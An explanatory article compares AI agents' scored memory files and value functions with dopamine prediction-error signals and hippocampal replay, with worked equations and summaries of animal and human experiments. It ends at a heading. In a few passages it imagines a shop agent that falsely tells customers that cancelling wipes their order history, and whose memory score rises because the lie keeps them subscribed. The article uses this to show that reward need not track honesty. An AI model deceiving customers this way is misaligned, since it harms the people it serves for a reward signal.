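# AI value stores compared with human memory, dopamine signals and hippocampal replay

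## The AI value store and the human reward and memory systems

A value store is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that holds learned estimates of how much reward a situation, an action or a stored experience leads to. Reward is a signal of how good an outcome was. It is computed by a piece of code called the reward function in an AI system, and by innate circuits in an animal, for instance when sugar reaches the tongue. Neuroscientists describe parts of the brain in similar terms. In their account, the brain uses signals from cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine to learn what to expect, and the hippocampus, a region animals need to form new memories of events and places, replays past experience during rest and sleep. Engineers have borrowed this vocabulary and now describe some AI agents as "sleeping", "dreaming" and "consolidating" between jobs.

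### An agent with a scored memory

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write text of its own. The engineers have frozen the model, so the agent's work changes only a separate file of records. After each request, the agent saves a record of what the customer wanted, what the agent did, and a score. For each new request, it picks out records of similar requests, ranks them by a mix of similarity and score, and adds the top few to the model's input before the model replies. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way and defines the score as an estimate of the reward to expect from using that experience on a similar request.

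*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a version of the same design in which success counts as +1 and failure as −1, and the score of every record that the model read during the task moves part of the way towards that number. If the step is three tenths of the distance, a new record with a score of 0 goes to 0.30 after one success and 0.51 after a second, and a failure then brings it back to about 0.06. The score changes whether or not the record helped. Working out which earlier events or choices deserve credit or blame for an outcome is called credit assignment, and this agent does it only by repetition. Over many tasks, a record that helps should end up with a higher average score than one that does not.

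Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, divide the credit more finely. Their agent checks what share of a record's words appear in the answer and raises the record's importance score accordingly. It never lowers the score, because a fact can go unused for ten sessions and then matter. When they let scores decay or take negative updates, the agent found 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points less of the evidence it needed for questions that draw on several facts. Their reason for never lowering the score is sensible, but a score that can only rise is closer to a count of past use than to an estimate of reward.

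At night, when no customers are writing, the shop's agent tidies its file. Published systems do this in several ways. The memory engine in *ElephantBroker* (2026) strengthens facts that proved useful, lets others fade, and stops automatically recalling any fact that has come up five or more times without a successful use. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes agents that condense single episodes into general procedures at fixed intervals and rank each procedure partly by its success rate. In *Auto-Dreamer*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to read a region of the memory and write a compact replacement. During training, the model was rewarded according to how well the agent then performed. Anthropic launched a commercial process called "dreaming" in May 2026, which reviews past sessions on a schedule and curates the agent's memory between them. The announcement,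 *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), mentions no reward score on individual memories, so the product matches the shop agent's nightly tidying but not its scoring.

A value store can also take a quite different form, without any list of records to read. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward by trial and error, the usual value store is a value function. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

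$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts for 8.1 now. The value of a situation is the expected return from it, given how the agent behaves. In a small problem, the value store can be a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network computes the estimates from the picture, and the value store is the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. Nobody can delete a single estimate from the network, because every estimate depends on weights that the others also use. The network often learns from a replay buffer, a separate list of past moves and their results. In either form, the value store serves as a critic, which estimates value, as opposed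 to an actor, which chooses actions.

### The parts of the brain in the comparison

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain, many of them in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), and their firing changes when reward comes unexpectedly. *Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021) reviews the argument that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus what the animal now expects, minus what it expected before. Dopamine reaches the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, where researchers think the synapses (connections between cells) hold learned values.

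The hippocampus deals with events. In a rat, many hippocampal cells fire only when the animal is in one particular spot, so a run along a track sets off a series of cells in order. When the rat later rests or sleeps, the same cells fire in sequence again, largely during brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) reports that this replay is about twenty times faster than the original sequence, which brings the signals of different cells close enough together in time to strengthen the synapses between them. Much replay happens in slow-wave sleep, the deep stage in which slow electrical waves pass over the brain. The paper also cites a study that found the hippocampus and the ventral striatum reactivating together in slow-wave sleep, with the cells for a place firing just before the cells that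 respond to reward. This joint reactivation, which involves two regions, is the closest thing in the brain to a record stored with a score.

Consolidation is the process that makes a new memory last and joins it to older knowledge. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) remarked that the term "really only labels the phenomenon" and set out to explain it. Damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares remote ones, so memories must come to depend on some other part of the brain as they age. In some patients this takes 15 years or more. Under their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus learns quickly from single events, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. Each time the hippocampus replays an event, synapses in the neocortex change a little,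 so the neocortex gradually learns from the hippocampus.

The argument for having two learners comes from artificial neural networks. Roscow and colleagues retell the case of a network that had learned to classify living things and was then trained on the penguin, which has feathers and wings but swims and does not fly. This worsened the network's answers about other birds. When the researchers mixed the penguin in with other birds, the network learned about the penguin and retained what it had learned about the others. Small steps and mixed examples therefore protect old knowledge, but an animal cannot always wait for more examples. Kumaran and colleagues describe one that meets a lion at a watering-hole. It needs a store that learns from that one event without overwriting everything else.

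The theory has changed since 1995. Kumaran and colleagues accept that the hippocampus supports some generalisation, and that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. They also give reward a larger role, proposing that the hippocampus replays surprising or rewarding events more often than they occur, so that rare but important experiences shape the neocortex disproportionately.

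### Part by part

The table pairs the parts of the AI systems with the brain parts that engineers and neuroscientists liken them to.

| Part of the AI system | Supposed counterpart in the brain | Where the pairing is already loose |
|---|---|---|
| Saved record of a task | Memory of an event in the hippocampus | The record is text; the hippocampus rebuilds a whole event from a part of it |
| Score on a record | Learned value in the synapses of the striatum | The agent keeps event and value in one entry; the brain seems to keep them in different regions |
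| Success or failure signal | Reward from innate circuits | Engineers choose the signal, and it often comes only once, at the end of a task |
| Correction of the score | Prediction error of dopamine neurons | The simplest version looks only at the final outcome, with no new expectations along the way |
| Nightly tidying | Replay in sharp-wave ripples; consolidation | Tidying edits text; replay reactivates cells and changes synapses |
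| Frozen language model | Neocortex, the slow learner | The neocortex learns from replay; the frozen model learns nothing |
| Replay buffer of a game-playing network | Replay in the hippocampus | Early buffers held exact copies and drew them at random; replay in the brain favours reward and can join up separate routes |

The shop's agent differs most from the theory in that its model is frozen, so it has a fast store but no slow learner for the store to train. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) notes that most agents keep what they learn as text that the model reads at the start of each session. A value network with a replay buffer is closer to the theory because its stored experiences are used to change its weights.

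Different teams also compare dopamine to different pieces of software. In Song and Xin's *D-MEM* (2026), an agent's memory is "dopamine-gated", meaning that a prediction error determines whether a message is stored at all. To calculate this error, the system judges the message's long-term usefulness and its surprise, or how much it differs from what the agent has stored. It then adds a small bonus to the surprise and multiplies the result by the usefulness. The calculation doesn't include reward, and the error can't be negative. With a bonus of 0.4, as in the paper's example, a message with no surprise but the highest usefulness gets an error of 0.4, which is enough for the agent to save it. On the standard account of dopamine, a fully expected event produces an error of zero and a disappointment produces a negative one. *Learning to Forget* (2026) compares dopamine to a gate that removes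 stale entries.

Writing about AI also borrows loosely from sleep research. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares an agent's dreaming to REM sleep, but the replay that Roscow and colleagues describe occurs particularly outside REM sleep. *Can an LLM dream?* starts from a hypothesis that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel put forward in 2021, that dreams help because they distort the day's events and so keep the brain from fitting them too closely. If Hoel is right, a faithful nightly summary lacks the distortion that makes dreams useful.

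Consolidating memories does not reliably help an AI agent in the way it is thought to help a brain. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first solved every one of a set of abstract puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it consolidate the correct solutions into a memory, and with that memory it failed on 46% of the same puzzles.

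### How the ideas travelled

Reinforcement learning took some of its first inspiration from research on animal behaviour. By 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton had published temporal-difference learning, a method that corrects each learned value using the prediction error at the next step. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague saw that the firing of dopamine neurons resembled that error. Neuroscientists then adopted the mathematics, and Roscow and colleagues credit the resulting theory with explaining a wide range of experimental findings.

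Roscow and colleagues treat the discoveries of replay in AI and in the brain as independent. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) tried three ways to speed up each of two standard learning methods. One was experience replay, in which the agent stores its experiences and trains on them again. The aim was to learn from fewer trials in the world, since each one takes time. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from rats and, according to *Phasor Agents* (2026), were the first to show that hippocampal cells replay a maze during later sleep. McNaughton then co-wrote the 1995 paper on complementary learning systems, which relied on simulated networks to explain why a brain would need replay.

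The two lines of research met in a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games, published between 2013 and 2015. It kept its latest one million experiences in a buffer and trained on random samples of them. Successive moments of play are so alike that a network trained on them in order overwrites what it learned earlier, which is the penguin problem again. Dharshan Kumaran of DeepMind told R&D World that complementary learning systems had inspired components of the program, with a memory buffer "akin to the hippocampus". Lin had already invented the buffer, so the theory probably contributed more a reason to expect it to work than a design. Ideas also passed from AI to neuroscience. *Replay in biological and artificial neural networks* (Kurth-Nelson and Dabney, 2019) recounts how engineers improved the buffer by replaying the most informative experiences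 first, and how neuroscientists later used a variant of that method as a model to explain recordings from brains.

Because the two fields borrow from each other, some resemblances between them are weak evidence of a common problem. When a neuroscientist describes the brain with equations from reinforcement learning, or an engineer names a module after the hippocampus, some of the likeness is built in. If two groups arrive at replay separately and for different reasons, that is better evidence that replay solves a problem any learner has. Builders of recent agents are often careful about such comparisons. Anand and colleagues disclaim any "biological or structural isomorphism", and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls replay during sleep only "a suggestive model" for tidying memory in idle periods.

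### Learned value, human values and three claims

A learned value is an estimate of future reward, whereas human values are what people care about and endorse on reflection, such as honesty or the welfare of others. Suppose the shop counts a request to cancel a subscription as a success whenever the customer stays. The agent falsely tells a customer that cancelling will wipe the order history, the customer stays, and the agent saves the record. The record's score rises each time the lie works again. After fifty such conversations, the score may be an excellent estimate of reward, even though the agent is behaving dishonestly. More learning from the same signal will not correct this, because nothing in the reward function measures honesty.

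People who compare AI value stores with the brain may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. One is the claim of resemblance, which holds that the two systems work alike in their equations, in their parts or only in what they achieve. Recordings from animals, experiments on people and patients' symptoms can all provide evidence for or against it.

The claim of usefulness is that copying the brain makes AI learn better. The test is whether an agent outperforms comparable agents that lack the copied part, so the truth about the brain hardly matters. Ye and colleagues adopt complementary learning systems "not as a biological claim", and still report that their agent beat the strongest rival by 7 percentage points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, with a memory one twelfth the size. This result supports separating fast note-taking from slow revision,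 and would do so even if the hippocampus turned out to work quite differently.

The claim about good values is that an AI that learns from reward and replay, as people do, would come to care about what people care about. Showing that its value store resembles the human systems and is useful would not establish this, because people whose dopamine neurons and hippocampus work normally can still be dishonest. The claim needs evidence about what the reward function measures and whether anything else in the agent keeps it honest when a lie would score higher.

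## The mathematics shared by AI value learning and models of the brain

The most precise evidence for resemblance is that both fields use the same equation for the reward prediction error. Treating a whole task as a single step reduces this equation to the simpler formula that updates the score on a stored record. This simplification removes most of what makes the full equation distinctive, so it matters which of the two an AI system uses.

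### From the prediction error to the score on a record

In symbols, the error δ is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

V(now) is the learned value of the situation, or state, that the learner is leaving, and V(next) is that of the state it enters. The reward on the way is r, and γ is the discount factor. Temporal-difference learning then corrects the old value:

$$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

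The arrow means "becomes", and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves. Because V(next) appears in the error, the learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. A state can gain value by leading to another state that already has some.

To rate actions as well as states, engineers replace V with Q, the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. For Zhang and colleagues, the action is the choice of a record to put in front of the language model. They first write the full temporal-difference update for Q and then simplify it by assuming that the task ends straight after the choice. Nothing remains to expect, V(next) is 0, and the error shrinks to r − Q:

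$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* gets the same formula by setting γ to 0. Either way, a task of fifty actions counts as one step with one reward at the end. Zhang and colleagues chose the one-step version to balance complexity against performance, and concede that it may be noisy for long tasks.

The short version computes a running average that gives recent results more weight. If the learning rate α is 0.3, the latest result makes up 30% of the score, the one before it 21% and the one before that about 15%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected score converges to the average reward of the tasks in which the agent uses the record, as long as the model stays frozen and the mix of tasks stays the same. The score itself keeps fluctuating, with a long-run variance of up to α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward. If α is 0.3 and a record's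 tasks succeed half the time, with success scored +1 and failure −1, the record's true value is 0, but its score has a standard deviation of about 0.42 and will often be above 0.4 or below −0.4. A smaller α reduces the fluctuation but slows learning.

### Three places and one reward

Suppose a rat runs through three places, A, B and C, and then finds sugar worth a reward of 1. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trial, the rat gets no reward and expects none when it moves from A to B, so the error is 0. The same happens between B and C. When the rat finds the sugar, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the value of C rises to 0.5. The values of A and B are still 0, so the rat has learned only about the last place before the sugar.

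The rat now rests and replays the run once. If the replay runs backward, it starts with C, where the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. B comes next and leads to C, so its error is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and its value becomes 0.34. The error at A is 0.9 × 0.34, which gives A a value of 0.15. If the replay runs forward instead, it updates A while B's value is still 0, so A stays at 0.

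| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first trial | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the trial and one backward replay | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| After the trial and one forward replay | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Correct values | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The forward replay has the same effect as a second run along the track. Without replay, A would first gain value on the third trial, and the first place on a ten-place track would first gain value on the tenth. A single backward replay after the first trial carries value back to the start, however long the track is. With α set to 1, that replay would also make all three values correct.

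The rat has still found sugar only once, and replay adds no information about how often the sugar is there. Replay spreads the credit for that one reward along the path and also counts the reward again, which is why C rises to 0.75. If the sugar turns up only one day in ten, the correct value of C is 0.1, but three replays of the lucky day would take it to 0.94. The rule also gives A credit merely for coming earlier, whether or not the rat had to pass through A to reach the sugar.

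The advantage of backward replay also depends on a learning rule in which each update looks only one step ahead. A learner that replays the route forward, adds up the discounted rewards and then updates its starting point would give A a value of 0.41 after one pass. So forward replay in an animal does not by itself rule out credit assignment.

### Two records, one success

The scored file has a different credit problem, because every retrieved record shares the reward, even if it didn't help. For example, a customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked, and the agent retrieves one record on issuing return labels and another on gift-wrapping kettles, which came up only because the wording was similar. The agent follows the first record, the customer gets a new kettle, and the reward is +1. If both records started at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.3, both scores rise to 0.30.

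Repetition can separate the two records only if they sometimes appear apart. Suppose the return record raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% and the gift-wrap record makes no difference. The return record's score then tends towards 0.8, the chance of success (0.9) minus the chance of failure (0.1). The gift-wrap record's score also tends towards 0.8 if it always appears beside the return record, but towards 0.4 if it does so in half of its appearances, and towards 0 if it never does.

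This does not contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues. The score does converge on the average reward when the record is present, but that is different from the reward the record adds. They also report a correlation of 0.86 between scores and success. Tasks in the lowest band of scores succeeded 21.5% of the time, and tasks in the highest band 88.1%. The scores predict success impressively well, but this may not show that the records help, because a record that mostly turns up in easy tasks would also have a high score and a high success rate, whether or not it helped.

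Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest Shapley values as one remedy. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average difference a member makes when it joins a group, taken over every order in which the members could join. In the kettle case, the return record would get the whole 40-point rise in the chance of success and the gift-wrap record would get nothing. This method requires testing the agent with every possible subset of the records, which means 4 conditions for two records and 32 for five, with several runs of each because success is partly luck.

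Updating each record separately can also give a useless record more credit than a proven one. Suppose the return record has a score of 0.8 when the useless gift-wrap record, with a score of 0, joins it for the first time. After another success, the return record gains 0.06 and the gift-wrap record gains 0.30, because each update depends only on the difference between the outcome and that record's own score. In many models of animal learning, all the cues present at one moment contribute to a single prediction, so a new cue gains little from an outcome that the others already predict. The total prediction here would be 0.8 and the shared error 0.2, and each record would gain only 0.06.

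Models of the brain have a further device for dividing credit, the eligibility trace. An active synapse acquires a temporary mark, which fades over time. When a prediction error arrives later, it changes each synapse in proportion to the mark that remains. In the mathematical version, each state has a trace e, which rises by 1 when the learner visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. The error then updates all states at once:

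$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta\,e$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the traces fade. On the rat's track with λ at 0.5, the traces at the moment of reward are 1 for C, 0.45 for B and 0.20 for A. One trial without replay therefore gives C a value of 0.50, B 0.23 and A 0.10. Traces and replay both solve the same problem, but a trace works only if it hasn't fully faded when the reward comes, while replay can connect an afternoon's events during the following night.

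In these terms, the scored file gives every record in the input a full mark that does not fade before the task ends, so a record the model read at the first step gets as much credit as one it read just before the solution. Fading traces would give less credit to earlier records. They would not resolve the kettle case, though, because a synapse that happened to be active is marked whether or not it contributed.

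### Choosing what to replay

A learner with many memories cannot replay them all in one night. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that an ideal learner would replay first whatever most increases its future reward. In the account that Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, give of the theory, each replay updates the value of one action, and its priority is a product of two terms:

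$$\text{priority} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

Gain is the extra reward the learner would collect on each visit to a state because the update changes what it does there. Need is the number of times the learner can expect to visit that state, with later visits discounted.

A rat at a junction might value the left path at 1 and the right path at 0, and always take the path it values more. If replaying a memory would correct the right path to 3, the rat would switch sides and collect 2 more on every visit, so the gain is 2. If a different memory would correct the left path from 1 to 4, the error is just as large, but the gain is 0 because the rat already goes left. Lowering a value also produces a gain if it changes the rat's choice. Correcting the left path to −1, for example, would send the rat right and save it 1 per visit. If the rat expects to return to the junction once, in two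 steps, the need is 0.81, and the first memory has a priority of 2 × 0.81 = 1.62.

The theory differs here from the AI method that Roscow and colleagues describe, which ranks stored experiences by the size of the prediction error. That method would treat the first two memories at the junction alike. Mattar and Daw's rule gives no weight to an error, however large, that doesn't change behaviour.

Gain and need also explain why replay might run in both directions. After a surprising reward, the gain is greatest at the step just before it. Once the learner has updated that step, the one before it becomes the most useful to replay, so the sequence runs backward. Before a run, the need is greatest for the places immediately ahead, so the sequence tends to run forward. Mattar and Daw simulated a straight track and a small maze, and the same rule produced both patterns. In their simulations, replay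 in this order also led to faster learning than replay in random order. Recordings from living animals are needed to test how closely the simulated patterns match real ones.

The theory describes what an ideal learner would replay but leaves open how a brain could determine this. To calculate the gain, the learner must know how an update would change its behaviour before making it. Mattar and Daw themselves called this unrealistic and offered no mechanism.

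Antonov and Dayan identify another gap in the theory, which assumes that the environment is fully known. They illustrate this with two slot machines. One pays out 51% of the time, and the player knows it. The player's best guess for the other is 50%, but the true figure could be far higher or lower. The original theory gives the larger gain to the familiar machine. Antonov and Dayan include the player's uncertainty in the state, so that replay can simulate what a few pulls of the unknown machine might reveal. Its estimated value then rises above that of the familiar one, because the player can stop if it pays out poorly and continue if it pays out well. The number of possible states of knowledge grows exponentially with the number of imagined pulls, so their model looks only a few steps ahead.

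The model in *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning* (Spens, Burgess and Behrens, 2025) learns by trial and error what Mattar and Daw calculate. A controller chooses what a simpler learner does during a "sleep" phase, and is rewarded according to how well that learner performs when it "wakes". In one task, 200 pictures of clothing enter a store that represents the hippocampus. The controller then takes three actions in a row, and for each it can train a classifier on stored pictures, update a generator that models what each kind of clothing looks like, or train the classifier on pictures from the generator.

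The controller learned different strategies depending on the data it received each day. When each day's data included all ten kinds of clothing, it replayed the stored pictures, and the classifier reached 41% accuracy, against 36% with generated pictures alone. When each day's data included only two kinds but the test covered all ten, replaying the stored pictures gave 17%, because new kinds overwrote old ones. The controller instead updated the generator and trained the classifier on its output, which gave 31%. In a second task, the learner had to find its way through a maze whose walls shifted a little each day. The controller learned to update a model of the maze and have the learner practise on simulated journeys. The learner reached its goal 82% of the time, compared with 16% when it replayed only the 50 real journeys in the store.

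Spens and colleagues also score each memory as the kettle case requires, by estimating how much worse the learner would do without it. Because this takes a lot of computation, the system tests only a sample and trains a small model to predict the rest. With the stored pictures, selecting by these estimates, with a rule to keep the selection varied, gave 44% accuracy, compared with 31% for random selection. Typical examples of a kind of clothing were most valuable at the first step of training, and unusual ones by the third. A memory's value in this model therefore changes with what the learner already knows, whereas the shop agent's file keeps one score per record and updates it only when a task ends.

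This is an early proposal as an account of the brain. In the clothing task, the system needs a separate set of labelled pictures to measure each memory's contribution, and Spens and colleagues list this as a drawback because a brain may have no such set. They also say the results about which items to replay need testing under other settings before anyone draws general conclusions.

### Deciding from a single episode

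The rules so far build up values by small corrections. *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (Lengyel and Dayan, 2007) proposes that the hippocampus supports a different way to decide. Earlier theories had given the brain two controllers, one that runs on habits and one that plans with a model of the world. Lengyel and Dayan added a third, episodic control, in which the learner remembers a particular occasion that went well and repeats what it did.

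On the rat's track, an episodic controller would store the whole return after the first trial, giving the correct values of 0.81 for A, 0.90 for B and 1 for C. Temporal-difference learning had learned only half of C's value by then. Lengyel and Dayan analysed a class of simple environments and concluded that episodic control helps most at the very start of learning, and where the world is complex and inference about it is noisy. A planner with a poor model makes errors at every step it simulates, and habits need many trials to form. Lengyel and Dayan used this analysis to interpret evidence that control passes from the hippocampus to the striatum. *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* describes this shift as an effect of repeated training.

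Exact repetition is rare outside the laboratory, which is the starting point of Gershman and Daw (2016), in *Reinforcement learning and episodic memory in humans and animals*. They argue that the simple tasks of most experiments miss important aspects of learning in the real world, and that records of individual events could help to fill the gap. One way to use such records is to average the returns of past episodes, weighting each by its similarity to the present:

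$$V(\text{now}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

G is the return of a past episode and w is its similarity to the current situation. If one past episode has a similarity of 0.8 and returned 10, and another has a similarity of 0.2 and returned 0, the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The learner can make this estimate even in a place it has never visited. Iyer (2025) writes in *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus* that values averaged over many experiences mirror the firing of dopamine neurons, but that averaging is not enough when a decision rests on one or a few episodes. Few behavioural experiments combine the two kinds of learning trial by trial, so it is still unclear how the brain divides the work between them.

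Learning from one episode is risky, since the episode may have been lucky or merely adequate. *Why might animals remember?* reports a comparison by Zeng and colleagues of three learning programs. The one that used episodic control learned fastest, but explored less and tended to get stuck on passable solutions. The one that used replay did better in the long run. Evolution might therefore favour a mind with several systems, although evidence that animals use episodic memory for such learning is harder to obtain than evidence that they use it to find hidden food.

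Agents with a scored memory are closer to episodic control than to the dopamine equation, since they too retrieve single past events by similarity. But an episodic controller records how well the episode itself went, while the score in Zhang and colleagues' system tracks how later tasks went when the model had the record to read. About 12% of the records in their highest score band describe failures, which a controller that simply repeats its best episodes would avoid. Zhang and colleagues interpret these as near misses with useful lessons, and their case studies support this for some records. Shared credit would produce the same pattern if the failures often appeared alongside records that helped.

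### What a formal match can show

The update Q + α(r − Q) is also known as exponential smoothing, and forecasters have long used it on sales figures, so using this formula is very little evidence that an agent resembles the dopamine system. The full prediction error is a better basis for comparison. Because it includes V(next), the error should move from the reward to the earliest sign of reward as learning proceeds, and physiologists can look for that shift in dopamine neurons. A match would support the comparison for value networks trained by temporal differences, but much less for a file of scored text.

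Even the full equation can be implemented by very different mechanisms. A program that stores values in a table overwrites one number, while a deep network adjusts many weights, which also changes its estimates for other states. On the standard account, the striatum changes synapses where dopamine arrives. So an experimenter who finds the error signal has learned what the brain computes but still has to find out how it does so.

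Models of replay differ even on its purpose. In Mattar and Daw's theory, each replay changes a stored value. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, a network learns when to pause and simulate a route, and these routes closely resemble replay recorded from rats in a similar maze. The network makes decisions through fast changes in activity, which could work alongside slower changes in synapses. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model that reproduces existing findings without assuming that replay optimises behaviour. Its replay follows principles of memory, and any benefit to later choices comes from stronger and better organised memories. If models with different assumptions can all reproduce patterns of replay, a good fit cannot show that the brain replays experience to assign credit. Testing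 that requires experiments for which the theories make different predictions.

None of these equations determines where r comes from. Zhang and colleagues take it from the environment, such as whether a program ran. If an engineer reversed its sign, every calculation above would still work, including the proof that the scores settle down, but the agent would learn to fail. If the shop rewards the agent for keeping a customer who wanted to cancel, backward replay will carry the credit from the retained customer to the lie about the order history, and then to the question that made the lie possible.

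## Experiments on dopamine as a teaching signal

In recordings from the 1990s, the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys closely matched the full prediction error. Most later experiments use rats and mice, because researchers can switch these neurons on and off in those animals. Several have found dopamine signals that the simple prediction-error equation does not explain. There is much less direct evidence from people.

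### Recordings from monkeys

In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague published recordings from dopamine neurons in macaques. *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, an overview in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes the experiment. A light came on, and the monkey then got a bit of apple or juice. At first the neurons did not respond to the light and fired faster when the juice arrived. After training, they fired in a burst as soon as the light came on. If no juice followed, their firing dipped.

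These responses match the equation. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore the discount for the short wait, the error at the juice is 1 for an untrained monkey, which expects nothing. Once the light has a learned value of 1, the error at the light is 1 because the light comes without warning. The error at the juice is then 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) report that 55 to 80% of recorded neurons behaved this way, depending on the experiment. They write that the basic finding is probably one of the most replicated in neuroscience. It holds best for neurons that project from the VTA to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the lower striatum. Dopamine neurons that project elsewhere often follow other patterns.

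### Switching the neurons on

Recordings cannot show that the burst causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound means sugar, and a flashing light is then added to the sound, the rat learns little about the light, even though it comes before sugar every time, because the sugar is no surprise.

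The rats first learned over 14 or 15 sessions that a sound meant sugar water. For the next four days, a cue light accompanied the sound. The experimenters had used a virus to make the rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and an optical fibre switched the neurons on for one second whenever the sugar water arrived. If prediction errors normally drive learning, this artificial burst should undo the blocking, so that the rats learn to associate the cue light with sugar water even though the sound already predicts it. One control group got the same stimulation between trials, and another lacked the gene that made the neurons respond.

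When the light later appeared alone, rats that had received the well-timed bursts looked for sugar more than either control group did. The effect was clear on the first test trial, but the average difference over all three trials fell just short of statistical significance.

In a second experiment, the experimenters instead removed the expected sugar, first replacing it with water and, in a later test, giving nothing at all. Ordinary rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated when the sugar was due kept coming to the sugar port, though they came less than before in the test without any reward. A day later, with the stimulation off, they still went to the port faster than the controls.

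Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation simply made the sugar taste better. They paired the stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer study that also concluded that dopamine teaches through a prediction error and not merely by making the reward seem better.

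So a burst of dopamine at the right moment is enough to make a rat learn about whatever came before it. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, other experimenters have shown that briefly silencing dopamine neurons mimics a disappointment. The rat may come to like the light, or it may only learn that the light means sugar. Neither result settles which, because the rat would go to the port in both cases.

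### Drugs and direct measurements in people

To change dopamine in healthy volunteers, researchers mostly have to use drugs. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues compared three groups. One took L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, another took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and the third took a placebo. In the task, as *Computational psychopharmacology* describes it, people chose between two abstract pictures, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. In other trials, with different pictures, they tried to avoid losses.

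*Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia* summarises an experiment in which L-dopa improved learning about gains and strengthened the prediction-error signal that brain scans detected in the ventral (lower) striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Haloperidol weakened both. Neither drug affected learning about losses.

The study became highly influential, but it was small. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* notes that each group had 13 people, and that L-dopa produced a stronger signal than haloperidol but not than placebo. That paper reports no such increase from L-dopa in its own volunteers, who were all men. An earlier analysis of the same men found that L-dopa had blunted the signal for better-than-expected outcomes. A study of older adults found a stronger signal with L-dopa, possibly because older people's dopamine systems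 work less well.

*Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* describes an attempt to repeat the 2006 experiment with the same task. It found no credible evidence that L-dopa improved learning or that the drugs changed the error signal. Both drugs did lower the decision threshold, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing, even though they are supposed to have opposite effects. The proposed explanation is that the 2 mg dose of haloperidol raises dopamine by blocking the receptors that dopamine neurons use to limit its release. Pessiglione's volunteers took 1 mg, according to *Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease*, so it is also uncertain whether haloperidol raised or lowered dopamine in the original experiment.

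Scans are also limited because they track blood oxygen, not dopamine itself. Brain surgery gives a rare chance to measure dopamine directly, and in 2016 Kenneth Kishida and colleagues used it to follow changes in patients' striatum within a fraction of a second. Dudhabhate and Costa count this study among the replications of the prediction error in other species. However, Kishida and colleagues reported two error signals on top of each other, one about the reward the person got and one about the reward another choice would have brought. If a patient expects to win 5 and wins 5, the ordinary error is 0. If the other choice would have paid 20, the second error is negative, and the simple equation has no term for it.

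### Looking back from the reward

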